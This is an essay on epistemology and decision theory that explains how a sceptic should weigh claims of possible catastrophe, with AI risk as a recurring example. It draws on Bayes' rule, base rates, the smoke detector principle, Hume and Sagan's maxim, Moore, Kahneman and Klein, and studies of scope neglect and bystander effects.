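# How to weigh arguments about a possible catastrophe when your first reaction is sceptical

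## What is being weighed, and what tools does it take?

People tend to hear that something terrible might happen well before they hear the arguments for it. A newspaper reports that a particle collider could destroy the Earth, or that artificial intelligence could slip out of human control, and readers have to judge the claim without knowing much physics or computer science. Philosophers, statisticians and psychologists have each worked on parts of this problem. They study how strongly a person should believe a claim given her evidence, how people misjudge rare dangers, and when a danger is worth guarding against.

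Suppose someone hears of one such disaster and finds it hard to believe. When pressed for a number, she puts the chance at 1 in 1,000. Then she learns that some specialists on the subject are worried.

Sceptical people often treat three questions as one: how likely the disaster is, whether the claim deserves investigation, and what anyone should do about it. "That will never happen" directly addresses only the first, though it can sound like an answer to all three.

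In the 1950s, philosophers of science debated where judging how likely something is ends and deciding how to act begins. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that nobody can accept a hypothesis without a value judgment, because the evidence is never complete and someone must decide when it is strong enough. We would want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how probable the Manhattan Project's scientists had required it to be, before the first atomic detonation, that no uncontrollable chain reaction would follow, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

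Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that the stakes matter but concluded that the scientist's job is to assign a probability, and that choosing how to act is a separate matter. A scientist who finds that a polio vaccine is probably free of active virus may not know whether it will be given to children or to pet monkeys, and a probability high enough to justify giving it to monkeys may not be high enough for children. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that settling on a probability already means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. That may be a fair point about scientists, but Jeffrey's division is still more useful for the sceptic, since she can keep her estimate of 1 in 1,000 and ask separately how to act on it.

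Jeffrey also considered Socrates' argument in Plato's *Meno* that we should inquire even if knowledge may be out of reach. "For amusement", Jeffrey valued the knowledge at 1,000 and calculated that inquiry is rational even if the probability of success is as low as .001, which is also the sceptic's figure. The 1,000 is invented, and the sceptic cannot spend an afternoon on every alarming claim she meets, but she can consistently think that a disaster is very unlikely and that an afternoon investigating it is worthwhile.

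### Changing a number when evidence arrives

A credence is how confident a person is in a claim, as a number from 0 to 1. The sceptic's is 0.001. A prior is the credence a person held before getting a given piece of evidence. Here, it is the sceptic's credence before she heard about the specialists. A good source for a prior is the base rate, which is how often something has happened in a class of similar cases. Most competitive forecasters start there, according to *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, and they distrust stories because most are too specific to be probable.

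Most alarming claims a person hears are false, so it is reasonable to start out sceptical, but it is harder to say how sceptical to be. If nine such claims in ten were false, the base rate would support a prior of 1 in 10 that a new one is true. A prior of 1 in 1,000 would require a much worse record or a reason specific to the claim.

Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century minister and mathematician Thomas Bayes, fixes how far a credence should move when evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds: the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999. The rule is then a single multiplication:

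new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a medical test, it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate (*Bayes' Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003).

Maguire and Looi (2024), in *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry*, work through the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The test detects 99% of those who have it and wrongly flags 1% of those who do not, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 99. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 99 gives 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10, so a patient who tests positive has a 9% chance of being ill. In a group of 1,000 people, about ten healthy people test positive alongside the one who is sick.

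A second positive result multiplies the odds by 99 again and brings the chance to 91%. This holds only if the two tests' errors are independent. If something in the patient's blood caused a false positive the first time, it will probably cause another, and the second result adds little evidence.

Doctors find this hard too. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's finding that clinicians gave the right answer in only 10% of cases when the problem was stated in the usual way, as conditional probabilities. Many confused the chance that a sick person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is sick.

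They leave out the base rate, which can matter more than the quality of the test. Maguire and Looi show this with a blood test for a rare brain inflammation, anti-NMDAR encephalitis. On favourable assumptions about the test, a random member of the public who tests positive has a 0.005% chance of having the disease, since only about six people in a million have it. Among patients with a first episode of psychosis, where the base rate is about 1%, someone who tests positive has an 8% chance.

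Strong evidence can still leave a claim improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives the example of a man who tests positive for heroin in a population where 3% use it. The result raises the probability that he is a user from 3% to about 23%, so the test is still much more likely to be wrong than right.

If the news about the specialists has a likelihood ratio of 2, the sceptic's estimate of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 1 in 500. A ratio of 10 raises it to about 1%, a ratio of 100 to about 9%, and a ratio of 1,000 to about even odds. If specialists would be just as worried whether or not the danger was real, the ratio is 1 and her estimate should not change. The right ratio depends on how often specialists worry about dangers that do not exist.

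### Two ways of being wrong

She can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that was not real. A missed warning is a real danger that somebody pointed out and others set aside. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, sets out the costs for the simple case in which a response gives complete protection; in slightly different words they are:

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
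|---|---|---|
| Respond | Cost of the response | False alarm: cost of the response |
| Do nothing | Missed warning: cost of the disaster | No cost |

Nesse's example is a noise that might be a lion. Running away costs 100 calories, and an attack costs 10,000. At a 1% chance of a lion, the expected loss from staying put, which is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size, is also 100 calories. So at anything above 1% it pays to run. An animal that ran at every noise with exactly a 1% chance of a lion behind it would be wrong 99 times in 100, and its policy would still be sound. (Nesse writes as if 99% of all its responses would be false alarms. That is true only at the threshold, since some noises are much more lion-like than others.)

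A long run of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that the people who raised them were foolish, since they may have been guarding against something much worse than a false alarm. The same multiplication applies to the sceptic. If a disaster would kill a million people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the expected loss is 1,000 lives. Whether a precaution is worth taking also depends on what it costs and how much of the danger it removes.

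False alarms can also do harm. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of restricting the open release of AI models. They point out that this would impose a definite loss on the people and companies who stand to benefit from those models, in order to guard against a speculative risk. Comparing a false alarm with a missed catastrophe takes a judgment about values as well as a probability, so people who agree on every probability may still disagree about which error is worse.

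### Small probabilities and tiny ones

A sceptic who calls a disaster "practically impossible" might mean that its probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a trillion, which differ by a factor of a billion.

People deal with small probabilities, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, when they buy insurance or agree to an operation. If the event recurs often enough, they can estimate its probability by counting how often it happens. Ordinary evidence can also raise small probabilities substantially. The medical test above, with its ratio of 99, raises 1 in 1,000 to 9%. The same evidence raises 1 in a trillion only to about 1 in 10 billion, which is still too small for anyone to act on in daily life.

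Tiny probabilities, such as 1 in a trillion, raise two difficulties that small ones, such as 1 in 1,000, mostly avoid. First, nobody observes them as frequencies, so they have to be calculated, and the calculation may be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) treats very low estimates for very large catastrophes as a methodological problem in its own right. Second, a tiny probability multiplied by a large enough loss still gives a large expected loss, and philosophers disagree about whether decisions should follow the expected loss in such cases. An argument that holds for one of these probabilities may therefore fail for the other.

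A forecaster's track record is a poor guide to how well they estimate very small probabilities, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same, except that they say 1% whenever the true probability is lower. A judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing the first forecaster score higher under logarithmic scoring, or a trillion under the Brier score. Both are standard methods of grading forecasts.

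These figures depend on the assumption that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%. A test made up entirely of rare events would work much faster. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, that outcome had about a 5% chance by her own estimates. But nobody has 300 events comparable to human extinction to ask about.

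### Events that have never happened

That lack of comparable cases affects the prior as well as the scoring. An unprecedented event has no direct base rate, and using the most similar past events instead can mislead. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from the number of deaths that AI has caused so far. This would probably give an extremely low chance of extinction, but the estimate would describe current systems, not the future ones that people worry about.

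Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that wiped out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates the frequency of small impacts to that of large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust most estimates of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects), but they make an exception for asteroid impacts.

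Where there is neither a record of past cases nor a settled theory, a probability can still express a degree of belief. Jeffrey explains this in terms of betting, using the example of ice on a particular lake. Someone willing to bet at odds of up to 4 to 1 that the ice will bear a skater is about four times as confident that it will hold as that it won't. The probability describes her confidence, so she can assign one without observing a long series of identical lakes.

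Some philosophers think a single probability can be more precise than the evidence supports. Suppose a stranger pulls three objects from a bag, in this order: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. On their view, the right credence that the next object is toothpaste may be a range, perhaps from 10% to 80%. The philosopher Adam Elga argued against this view in a 2010 paper, which Grilo (2026) summarises in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*.

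Elga imagines two bets on rain, offered one straight after the other. Bet A wins $15 if the day is dry and loses $10 if it rains. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if the day is dry, so anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever the weather. Bet A is worth taking on its own only if the chance of rain is below 60%. A person whose credence in rain ranges from 10% to 80% has no firm reason to take either bet, so the most natural rules for acting on ranges let her refuse both and miss a certain $5. She could use the midpoint, 45%, but then she would be relying on a precise number.

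Michael St Jules replied in the comments under Grilo's post that she can foresee the trap and take bet A to avoid it. He also asked whether ranges are any worse than choosing a precise figure because it happened to come to mind. The sceptic probably doesn't need to resolve this dispute. "Somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" may be a more honest report of what she thinks than 1 in 1,000. She then needs to check whether her decision would change at either end of that range.

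A more radical worry is that evidence may never narrow the range. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an online essay of February 2026, gives the example of a new AI system that finds a great many unknown security holes in software. One camp raises its estimate of disaster because it concludes that the technology is outrunning human control. The other lowers its estimate because it expects the shock to prompt regulators to act. If both camps' theories fit everything observed so far equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is about 1 and each side keeps its prior. That condition may not hold, because theories about AI rest on claims about algorithms, economics and institutions, and people can test many of those claims without waiting for a catastrophe. The essay concludes that a single precise figure is an illusion, but not that any number is as good as any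 other.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further on government policy. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a doubter by pointing to past cases or a reliable theory, but that estimates of extinction from AI have neither to support them, so they are guesses expressed as numbers. They accept such forecasts as an academic exercise or an aid to private decisions, but object to basing public policy on numbers that nobody can justify to the people the policy burdens. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus and disclosed this, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique events are useful and can serve policy as well.

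Even if the critics are right, their argument does not favour the sceptic. Aryeh Englander, a reader of the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, asked whether the uncertainty applies to both sides, since if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that precautions are unnecessary. A sceptic's estimate of 1 in 1,000, with no record or theory to support it, is as much a guess as a worried specialist's 1 in 10.

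## How much is a first sceptical reaction worth as evidence?

The sceptic heard the claim, found it hard to believe, and guessed 1 in 1,000 when someone pressed her for a number. Her disbelief is evidence against the claim only if she feels it more often about false claims than about true ones, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often. Philosophers and essayists have offered several reasons for giving such disbelief a lot of weight.

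### Extraordinary claims and low priors

The astronomer Carl Sagan made the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" famous, using the now standard wording in 1977, but the idea is much older. *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* (O'Toole, 2021) traces it back to Benjamin Bayly, who wrote in 1708 that very extraordinary matters "will require a very extraordinary proof". The best-known precursor is the philosopher David Hume's 1748 essay on miracles, in which he held that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. In 1810 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that the more extraordinary a fact is, the more it needs strong proofs.

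The psychologist Steven Pinker reads Hume, Laplace and Sagan as putting Bayes' rule into words. On this reading, an extraordinary claim has a low prior, and extraordinary evidence has a high likelihood ratio. The ratio must exceed the prior odds against a claim to make it more likely true than false, so a claim with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 needs a ratio above 999.

Laplace's example was an urn holding a million balls, all white except for one black one. Suppose someone draws a ball and a witness says it was black. If the witness always recognises a black ball but calls a white one black once in 1,000 times, the likelihood ratio is 1,000. The report raises the chance that the ball was black from 1 in a million to about 1 in 1,000, so the witness is almost certainly wrong.

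Now suppose that the balls are numbered, and a witness who misreads one number in 1,000 reports that ball 482,113 came out. That draw also had a prior of 1 in a million, but this time we should believe him. If he had misread the ball, he could have named any of 999,999 wrong numbers, so he was very unlikely to name this one by mistake. The likelihood ratio is about a billion. A single report from an ordinary witness can therefore be extraordinary evidence in Pinker's sense.

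It is harder to say which claims are extraordinary. Truzzi, a sociologist who published a version of the maxim in 1975, defined the extraordinary as the unexpected, and conceded that what people expect depends on their experience. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, points out that someone who had always lived in the tropics would find it extraordinary that water can turn solid. He prefers a stricter definition, which he finds in Hume. Under this definition, a claim is extraordinary only if a massive body of existing evidence directly contradicts it, not if it is merely new or at odds with what most people think.

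Deming objects that people use the maxim against claims that are merely new. In 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had struck North America 12,900 years ago and caused a sudden cooling. They pointed to iridium, glass spherules and signs of widespread fire in sediments of that date. Two critics called this an extraordinary claim that required extraordinary evidence. But asteroids do hit the Earth, and another impact would not violate any law of nature. Scientists still dispute whether this one happened, and the critics may be right about it.

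Most predictions of disaster are more like the asteroid than the miracle. The claim that a new technology could wreck civilisation contradicts much less than the claim that a dead man got up and walked, which contradicts everything people have observed about the dead, because nobody has seen how a civilisation fares with that technology. The sceptic may still be right to give the prediction a low prior, but she needs another reason, such as the poor record of alarming claims in general.

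The maxim also requires weaker evidence when the claim is only that something *might* happen. If a 1% chance of the disaster would justify a precaution, the sceptic needs a likelihood ratio of only about 10 to reach 1%, which fairly ordinary evidence could provide.

### Turning an argument round

Some arguments for a coming disaster seem sound at every step but reach an unbelievable conclusion. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore faced a similar problem when other philosophers argued from plausible principles that nobody can know that physical objects exist. Moore replied that he was more certain that the pencil in front of him existed than that their principles were true, so at least one of the principles had to be false. If an argument is valid, its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false, but its validity doesn't settle whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise.

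Suppose an argument for a disaster has five independent premises and the sceptic finds each of them 90% likely. The chance that all five are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 59%. With ten such premises it would be 35%. So a long argument can be much weaker than any of its steps, and a listener who nods at each one may end up more convinced than she should be. (The disaster might also happen for some other reason, so strictly 59% is a minimum.)

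But 59% is still almost 600 times her own estimate, so she cannot consistently accept both. Even if the five claims are not independent, the probability that all of them are true is at least 50% when each is 90% likely. If she sides with Moore, she has to treat her disbelief as evidence against the premises. If we assume for simplicity that the disaster can happen only if all five are true, getting from 59% down to 1 in 1,000 takes evidence about 1,440 times more probable if the conclusion is false than if it is true. The ratio for the medical test in the previous section was 99. Moore could plausibly claim evidence that strong about a pencil he was looking at, but it is much harder to claim it for a hunch about the future of a technology.

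Moore's reply has the advantage, often overlooked by people who demand a rebuttal, that the sceptic does not have to say which premise is wrong. If she learned that the conclusion was false, her credence in each of the five premises would fall only from 90% to about 76%. Each would still seem more likely true than false, even though at least one would have to be false.

People who worry about AI often reply that disaster could come about in many ways, not just through a single chain of premises. The same arithmetic then works against the sceptic. If there are five independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 41%. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, is unsure which picture fits. He observes that breaking the risk into steps tends to produce lower estimates. That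 could mean the method is biased, as some of the worried argue, or that disaster really does require several things to go wrong. He gives some weight to both explanations but leans towards the second.

Sempere also distrusts long arguments whose concepts are vague. His example is the argument that a land value tax cannot distort anyone's decisions because the supply of land is fixed. Many people have found it convincing, but someone has to measure the land's value, and that may introduce inefficiency. An argument about AI thirty years from now has more room for this sort of error, because its terms refer to systems that do not exist yet.

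### Arguments that a listener cannot judge

All of this assumes that the sceptic can tell roughly how good a premise is. Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* is about what to do when she can't. When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it so convincing that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so foolish. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all, and he went back and forth several more times.

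Alexander stopped being persuaded by Velikovsky when he read other cranks. Many were nearly as convincing, but their theories were incompatible: the story of Noah's Flood cannot be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and that he should believe the professors of archaeology and stop weighing the arguments himself. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, the likelihood ratio of a convincing argument is 1, and he should keep his prior.

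A law student who read the essay suggested a case where this kind of stubbornness may have served someone well. In 1927, when eugenics had eloquent and well-educated defenders, the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation in *Buck v. Bell*. The only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic who the student thought was wrong about everything else. Butler wrote no opinion, so nobody can say whether he saw what was wrong with the arguments or just refused to be moved by them. The student conceded that Butler might have been lucky.

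Sempere adds a reason to discount even the arguments that the sceptic can follow. People who find AI risk plausible may spend years developing the case for it, while someone whose first reaction is that the chance can't be more than one in a million will usually work on something else and never write a careful rebuttal. A newcomer who reads everything available will then find the worried side better prepared, whether or not it is right. The forecasters Sempere quotes compare this with Christian apologetics, but one of them points out that defenders of evolution, who were right, built up a similar stock of ready answers to creationists.

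These are good reasons for her not to let a clever argument move her from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. They are much weaker reasons for starting at 1 in 1,000, since Alexander's rule is only to keep whatever prior she has. The rule also applies to arguments against a disaster. Alexander found the debunkers as irresistible as Velikovsky, and a sceptic who cannot judge the case for a disaster probably cannot judge a confident essay that dismisses it either.

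Alexander relies on the specialists rather than his own hunches about the Bronze Age, and in Velikovsky's case they were almost unanimous. When some of the specialists are raising the alarm, following his example means finding out what the others think. He also limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he is glad that some people don't adopt it. He thinks these people are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but that only they can discover that a belief everybody holds is wrong.

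### Where intuition works

Some people's hunches are worth far more than their arguments. In the 1980s, researchers asked commanders of firefighting crews how they chose between options. The commanders usually considered only one option, which was usually good enough. Gary Klein, who led that research, later wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) with Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition failed. The two had expected to disagree, but they report that they mostly agreed.

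Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition. A nurse in a neonatal unit senses that a baby is developing an infection before the blood test shows it, because she has seen many sick babies and learned the signs, including some she can't name. Such intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable signs, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess and firefighting offer both, but picking individual stocks doesn't. Neither does forecasting political events many years ahead, and they think experts are bound to fail at that.

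Feedback can also mislead. In one story, an early twentieth-century physician seemed to be good at sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his hunches look correct.

People can't distinguish a trained hunch from an untrained one by how it feels, and their confidence depends more on how consistent the available information is than on how good it is. So a sceptic's feeling of certainty that the disaster won't happen is weak evidence, and we have to ask where she could have learned to judge whether such disasters will happen.

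It is hard to see how anyone could have learned from experience to judge whether an unprecedented disaster is likely. A layman has never seen the early signs of one, whether or not the disaster followed. Specialists have trained intuitions about smaller questions. A virologist may have a good sense of whether an experiment will work, and an AI researcher of whether a model will improve with more training, but neither has practised predicting the collapse of a civilisation. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise, and they regard it as normal among professionals. It leads to overconfidence, because people who are good at one task are asked about a neighbouring one and answer just as confidently. Simple statistical formulas often beat human judges where the signs are weak, but building one requires many similar past cases, which an unprecedented disaster doesn't have.

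This counts against the worried specialist's gut feeling as much as the sceptic's. It does not count against specialists' models, measurements or explicit arguments, which other people can check.

The sceptic may have a trained intuition about alarming claims in general, because she has heard them all her life and seen what became of many of them. If her sense that "this sounds like the sort of thing that comes to nothing" draws on that experience, it is a rough base rate and deserves some weight. But the feedback she learned from is poor. Years can pass before anyone knows whether a warning was right, and she could not have survived to see a prediction of human extinction come true, so all the ones she has lived through look like false alarms.

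### Dangers that do not feel real

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described the opposite problem of accepting an argument without feeling it. He worked on AI risk for years without feeling afraid of it. He pictured charred cities when he thought about nuclear war, but when he asked a colleague how to imagine AI killing everyone, the colleague said "whirling knives". At first he took his lack of fear as a sign that the argument might be wrong. By 2023 he gave it less weight, largely because of how people react to war and to their own deaths.

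Young men have gone cheerfully to wars they knew would be horrible. Some would have said beforehand that they would probably see friends die, and they would still have been shocked when it happened. Everyone knows that they will die, yet people are still shocked to learn that they have months to live. In both cases, people were calm beforehand without having found any reason to doubt what was coming. If people feel calm about distant dangers whether or not the dangers are real, then feeling calm is little evidence either way, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

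Carlsmith thinks this affected his own numbers. In a report on AI risk he gave a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, and a 65% chance that the kind of AI that could cause it would exist by then. Together the figures implied that once such AI existed, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that level of confidence would justify, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

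Carlsmith's comparisons with war and death differ from the case of AI in one important way. People had excellent evidence for both dangers, because there had been many wars before 1914 and everybody's ancestors are dead. For AI, they have only a disputed argument. The comparisons show that an absence of fear is weak evidence of safety, but they don't show that the danger is real. Fear felt close to the supposed danger can mislead too, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Someone with a phobia of flying should not raise her estimate of the chance of a crash because she knows she will panic on the plane. How much people who are calm now should defer to the fear they may feel later is a question about how beliefs ought to change over time.

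Carlsmith still thinks gut feelings can be an important signal. He warns that people who urge others to ignore them may be bypassing a useful defence, deliberately or not, and he asks readers to be warier than usual of his own essay for this reason.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk* (existential risk) recommends that people with such doubts put them into words and discuss them. Other people need to hear the doubts if they are sound, and if they are mistaken, plenty of others probably share them and would benefit from seeing the answer. One commenter objected that such doubts are normal and that exploring them may achieve as little as screaming to get rid of anger.

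Another reply to the post shows how examining a sceptical reaction can produce a specific doubt. Its list of sceptical thoughts includes the question of why machines that took control from humans would go on to exterminate them. That is much more useful than "this can't be right", because it disputes only one step of the argument, from losing control to dying out. The reply's author admitted that the list made his thinking look tidier than it was. In practice he engages with lots of arguments and then checks his gut feeling about them.

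Sempere is reluctant to turn his unease into arguments, because he suspects that the reasons he can articulate may be rationalisations and that the unease itself may be the better evidence. Part of his unease concerns people more than arguments. He had seen newcomers to AI-risk circles grow more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, and he notes that taking people out of their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to both true and false beliefs. He also worries that he may have made himself impossible to persuade, so he lists things that could still change his mind, such as trying the latest AI models himself or seeing whose predictions come true.

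Sempere himself still put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%. He was arguing against people who said 80% or more. A sceptic who uses his reasons to defend 1 in 1,000 is defending a figure a hundred times lower than his.

### Strange or improbable?

Carlsmith first heard about AI risk at a picnic in 2013. He laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. The resemblance to a film made the idea sound silly but had no bearing on whether it was true.

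Strange claims can have ordinary proofs. In an essay on careless uses of Sagan's maxim, Sean McMahon gives the example that every minute you breathe in some of the molecules from Julius Caesar's dying breath. One breath contains about ten thousand billion billion molecules, and the atmosphere holds about that many breaths, so once the air has mixed, each breath contains roughly one of Caesar's molecules. Anyone who rejects the claim at first but accepts it after seeing the arithmetic was reacting to how it sounded. What sounds strange also depends on the people around you. Alexander remarks that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work.

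A sceptic can check her reaction by rewording the claim without changing its meaning. "Machines will take over the world" and "people will lose the ability to correct or switch off the software that runs their economies and armies" describe much the same event. If she gives the first a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the second 1 in 20, the wording has affected at least one of her estimates. It may be the higher one, because sober language can make a bad idea sound reasonable.

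Then she can vary the claim while keeping it equally strange. A disaster must be at least as likely within the next thousand years as within the next ten, and one that kills a million people or more must be at least as likely as one that kills everybody. If she gives all of these the same flat "no", she has not been estimating a probability. If her answers differ, she can ask which step in the story she finds hardest to believe, and put it to someone who knows the subject.

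She may find that she can't name a step she doubts, and that the claim just sounds mad. Her reaction is still some evidence, because most claims that sound mad are false. But she probably relied on that fact when she first put the probability at 1 in 1,000, and she can't count it again as a reason to dismiss the arguments.

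## Which errors lead people to dismiss disasters, and which to exaggerate them?

The wording of a claim can distort a first estimate, and so can many other things psychologists have studied. Some would make the sceptic's 1 in 1,000 too low, some would make it too high, and several could do either.

### Learning the odds from experience

Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. Their doctor knows the same figure, but has also vaccinated many children and has probably never seen it happen. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, suggest that this is one reason doctors and parents disagree. Their experiment tested whether people treat a rare event differently when they learn about it from experience instead of reading about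 it.

Researchers offered 100 students in Haifa choices between gambles, for small amounts of real money. In one problem, the students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or run a 10% risk of losing 32. Half the students read these odds on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see its possible outcomes, before making a single choice that counted. Among the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who pressed the buttons. Across six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction we would expect if people who learn by sampling give rare events too little weight.

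The students typically pressed the buttons only about 15 times in all. In so few tries, most people see a rare event less often than its probability implies, or never see it. In the problem above, 12 of the 25 students who sampled saw the big loss less often than expected. All 12 gambled, compared with 6 of the other 13.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed these data and concluded that the students had seen too few rare events, not that they had a blind spot for them. When they repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked for estimates of the odds, the estimates closely matched what each student had seen, with a typical correlation of .97.

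The gap was smaller in later experiments. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 points. It was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and close to zero on the same measure when both options were risky. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained even when people saw the rare event about as often as its probability implied.

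If Fox and Hadar are mostly right, the sceptic can't fix the problem by thinking harder about what she has seen. A disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year has a 95% chance of not happening in fifty years. She may remember those fifty years perfectly and still have learned almost nothing about the risk. Asking her neighbours doesn't enlarge the sample, because they lived through the same fifty years.

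### Calm company

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked people to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent. When participants were alone, 75% left to report it. When three participants sat together, somebody reported it 38% of the time. When one participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, the participant reported it 10% of the time. These figures come from a 2008 survey by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI (Yudkowsky, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*).

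If each person in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a person alone, and had acted independently, somebody would have reported it 98% of the time. The usual explanation for why groups reported it less often is that people who are unsure whether something is an emergency look at how others are reacting. Since they all try to appear composed while they look, they all see calm faces. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

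People also feel less responsible when others could act. In a companion experiment, Darley and Latané let students overhear what seemed to be an epileptic seizure (*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, 1968). Some students believed that nobody else could hear it, and others that one or four more people could. They were slower to report the seizure when they thought others were listening. The students couldn't see each other, so calm faces can't explain the result.

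Bystanders do sometimes intervene. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a cross-national study of video footage of real aggressive conflicts, which found that somebody usually stepped in, and that this was more likely when more people were present. A street fight is easier to recognise than smoke from a vent, which might be steam. A warning about a disaster that may be years away seems more like the smoke, though nobody in these experiments was judging anything so distant.

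Other people's calm is evidence against a danger only if they would have been worried had it been real. A sceptic may take comfort because nobody she knows is worried, but if they have never looked into the danger and are all taking their cue from each other, they would be calm either way. Alarm could spread the same way through a group whose members all look frightened, which is roughly what Sempere suspected of AI-risk circles in the San Francisco Bay Area.

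### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

People's concern doesn't seem to grow in proportion to the number of victims, even though the expected loss does. In the best-known demonstration, a 1993 study that Yudkowsky describes, William Desvousges and colleagues told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and asked how large a tax increase they would accept to pay for nets. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

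This result has more than one possible explanation. Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues proposed that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and choose an amount based on how they feel about that image. Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had earlier suggested that people are paying for the satisfaction of having helped. A third suggestion is that they name whatever amount they would give to "the environment" in general. If either of the last two explanations is right, the survey didn't measure how much people value birds, so it can't show that they value 200,000 no more than 2,000. There is room for such doubts because nobody had to pay and each group saw only one number, and it is hard to know whether 20,000 dead birds is a lot without a comparison.

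The same result appears with risks to human life. In a study by Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell, increasing the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold raised the amount people would pay to remove it only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

Psychologists call this scope neglect, and worried people often cite it to explain why others care so little about enormous disasters. But the bird study doesn't show which of the three sums was wrong. People may have offered too little for 200,000 birds or too much for 2,000. Similarly, someone who reacts about as strongly to a disaster that kills a thousand people as to one that kills a billion may be reacting too weakly to the second, too strongly to the first, or both.

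### Vivid deaths and detailed stories

In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various things kill. According to Yudkowsky, people greatly overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. They also wrongly thought homicide killed more people than either diabetes or stomach cancer.

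A natural explanation is that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and they have read about more murders than deaths from diabetes. A follow-up study counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors correlated with the coverage at .85 and .89. This doesn't prove that the newspapers caused the errors, since editors and readers may both find murder more interesting than diabetes.

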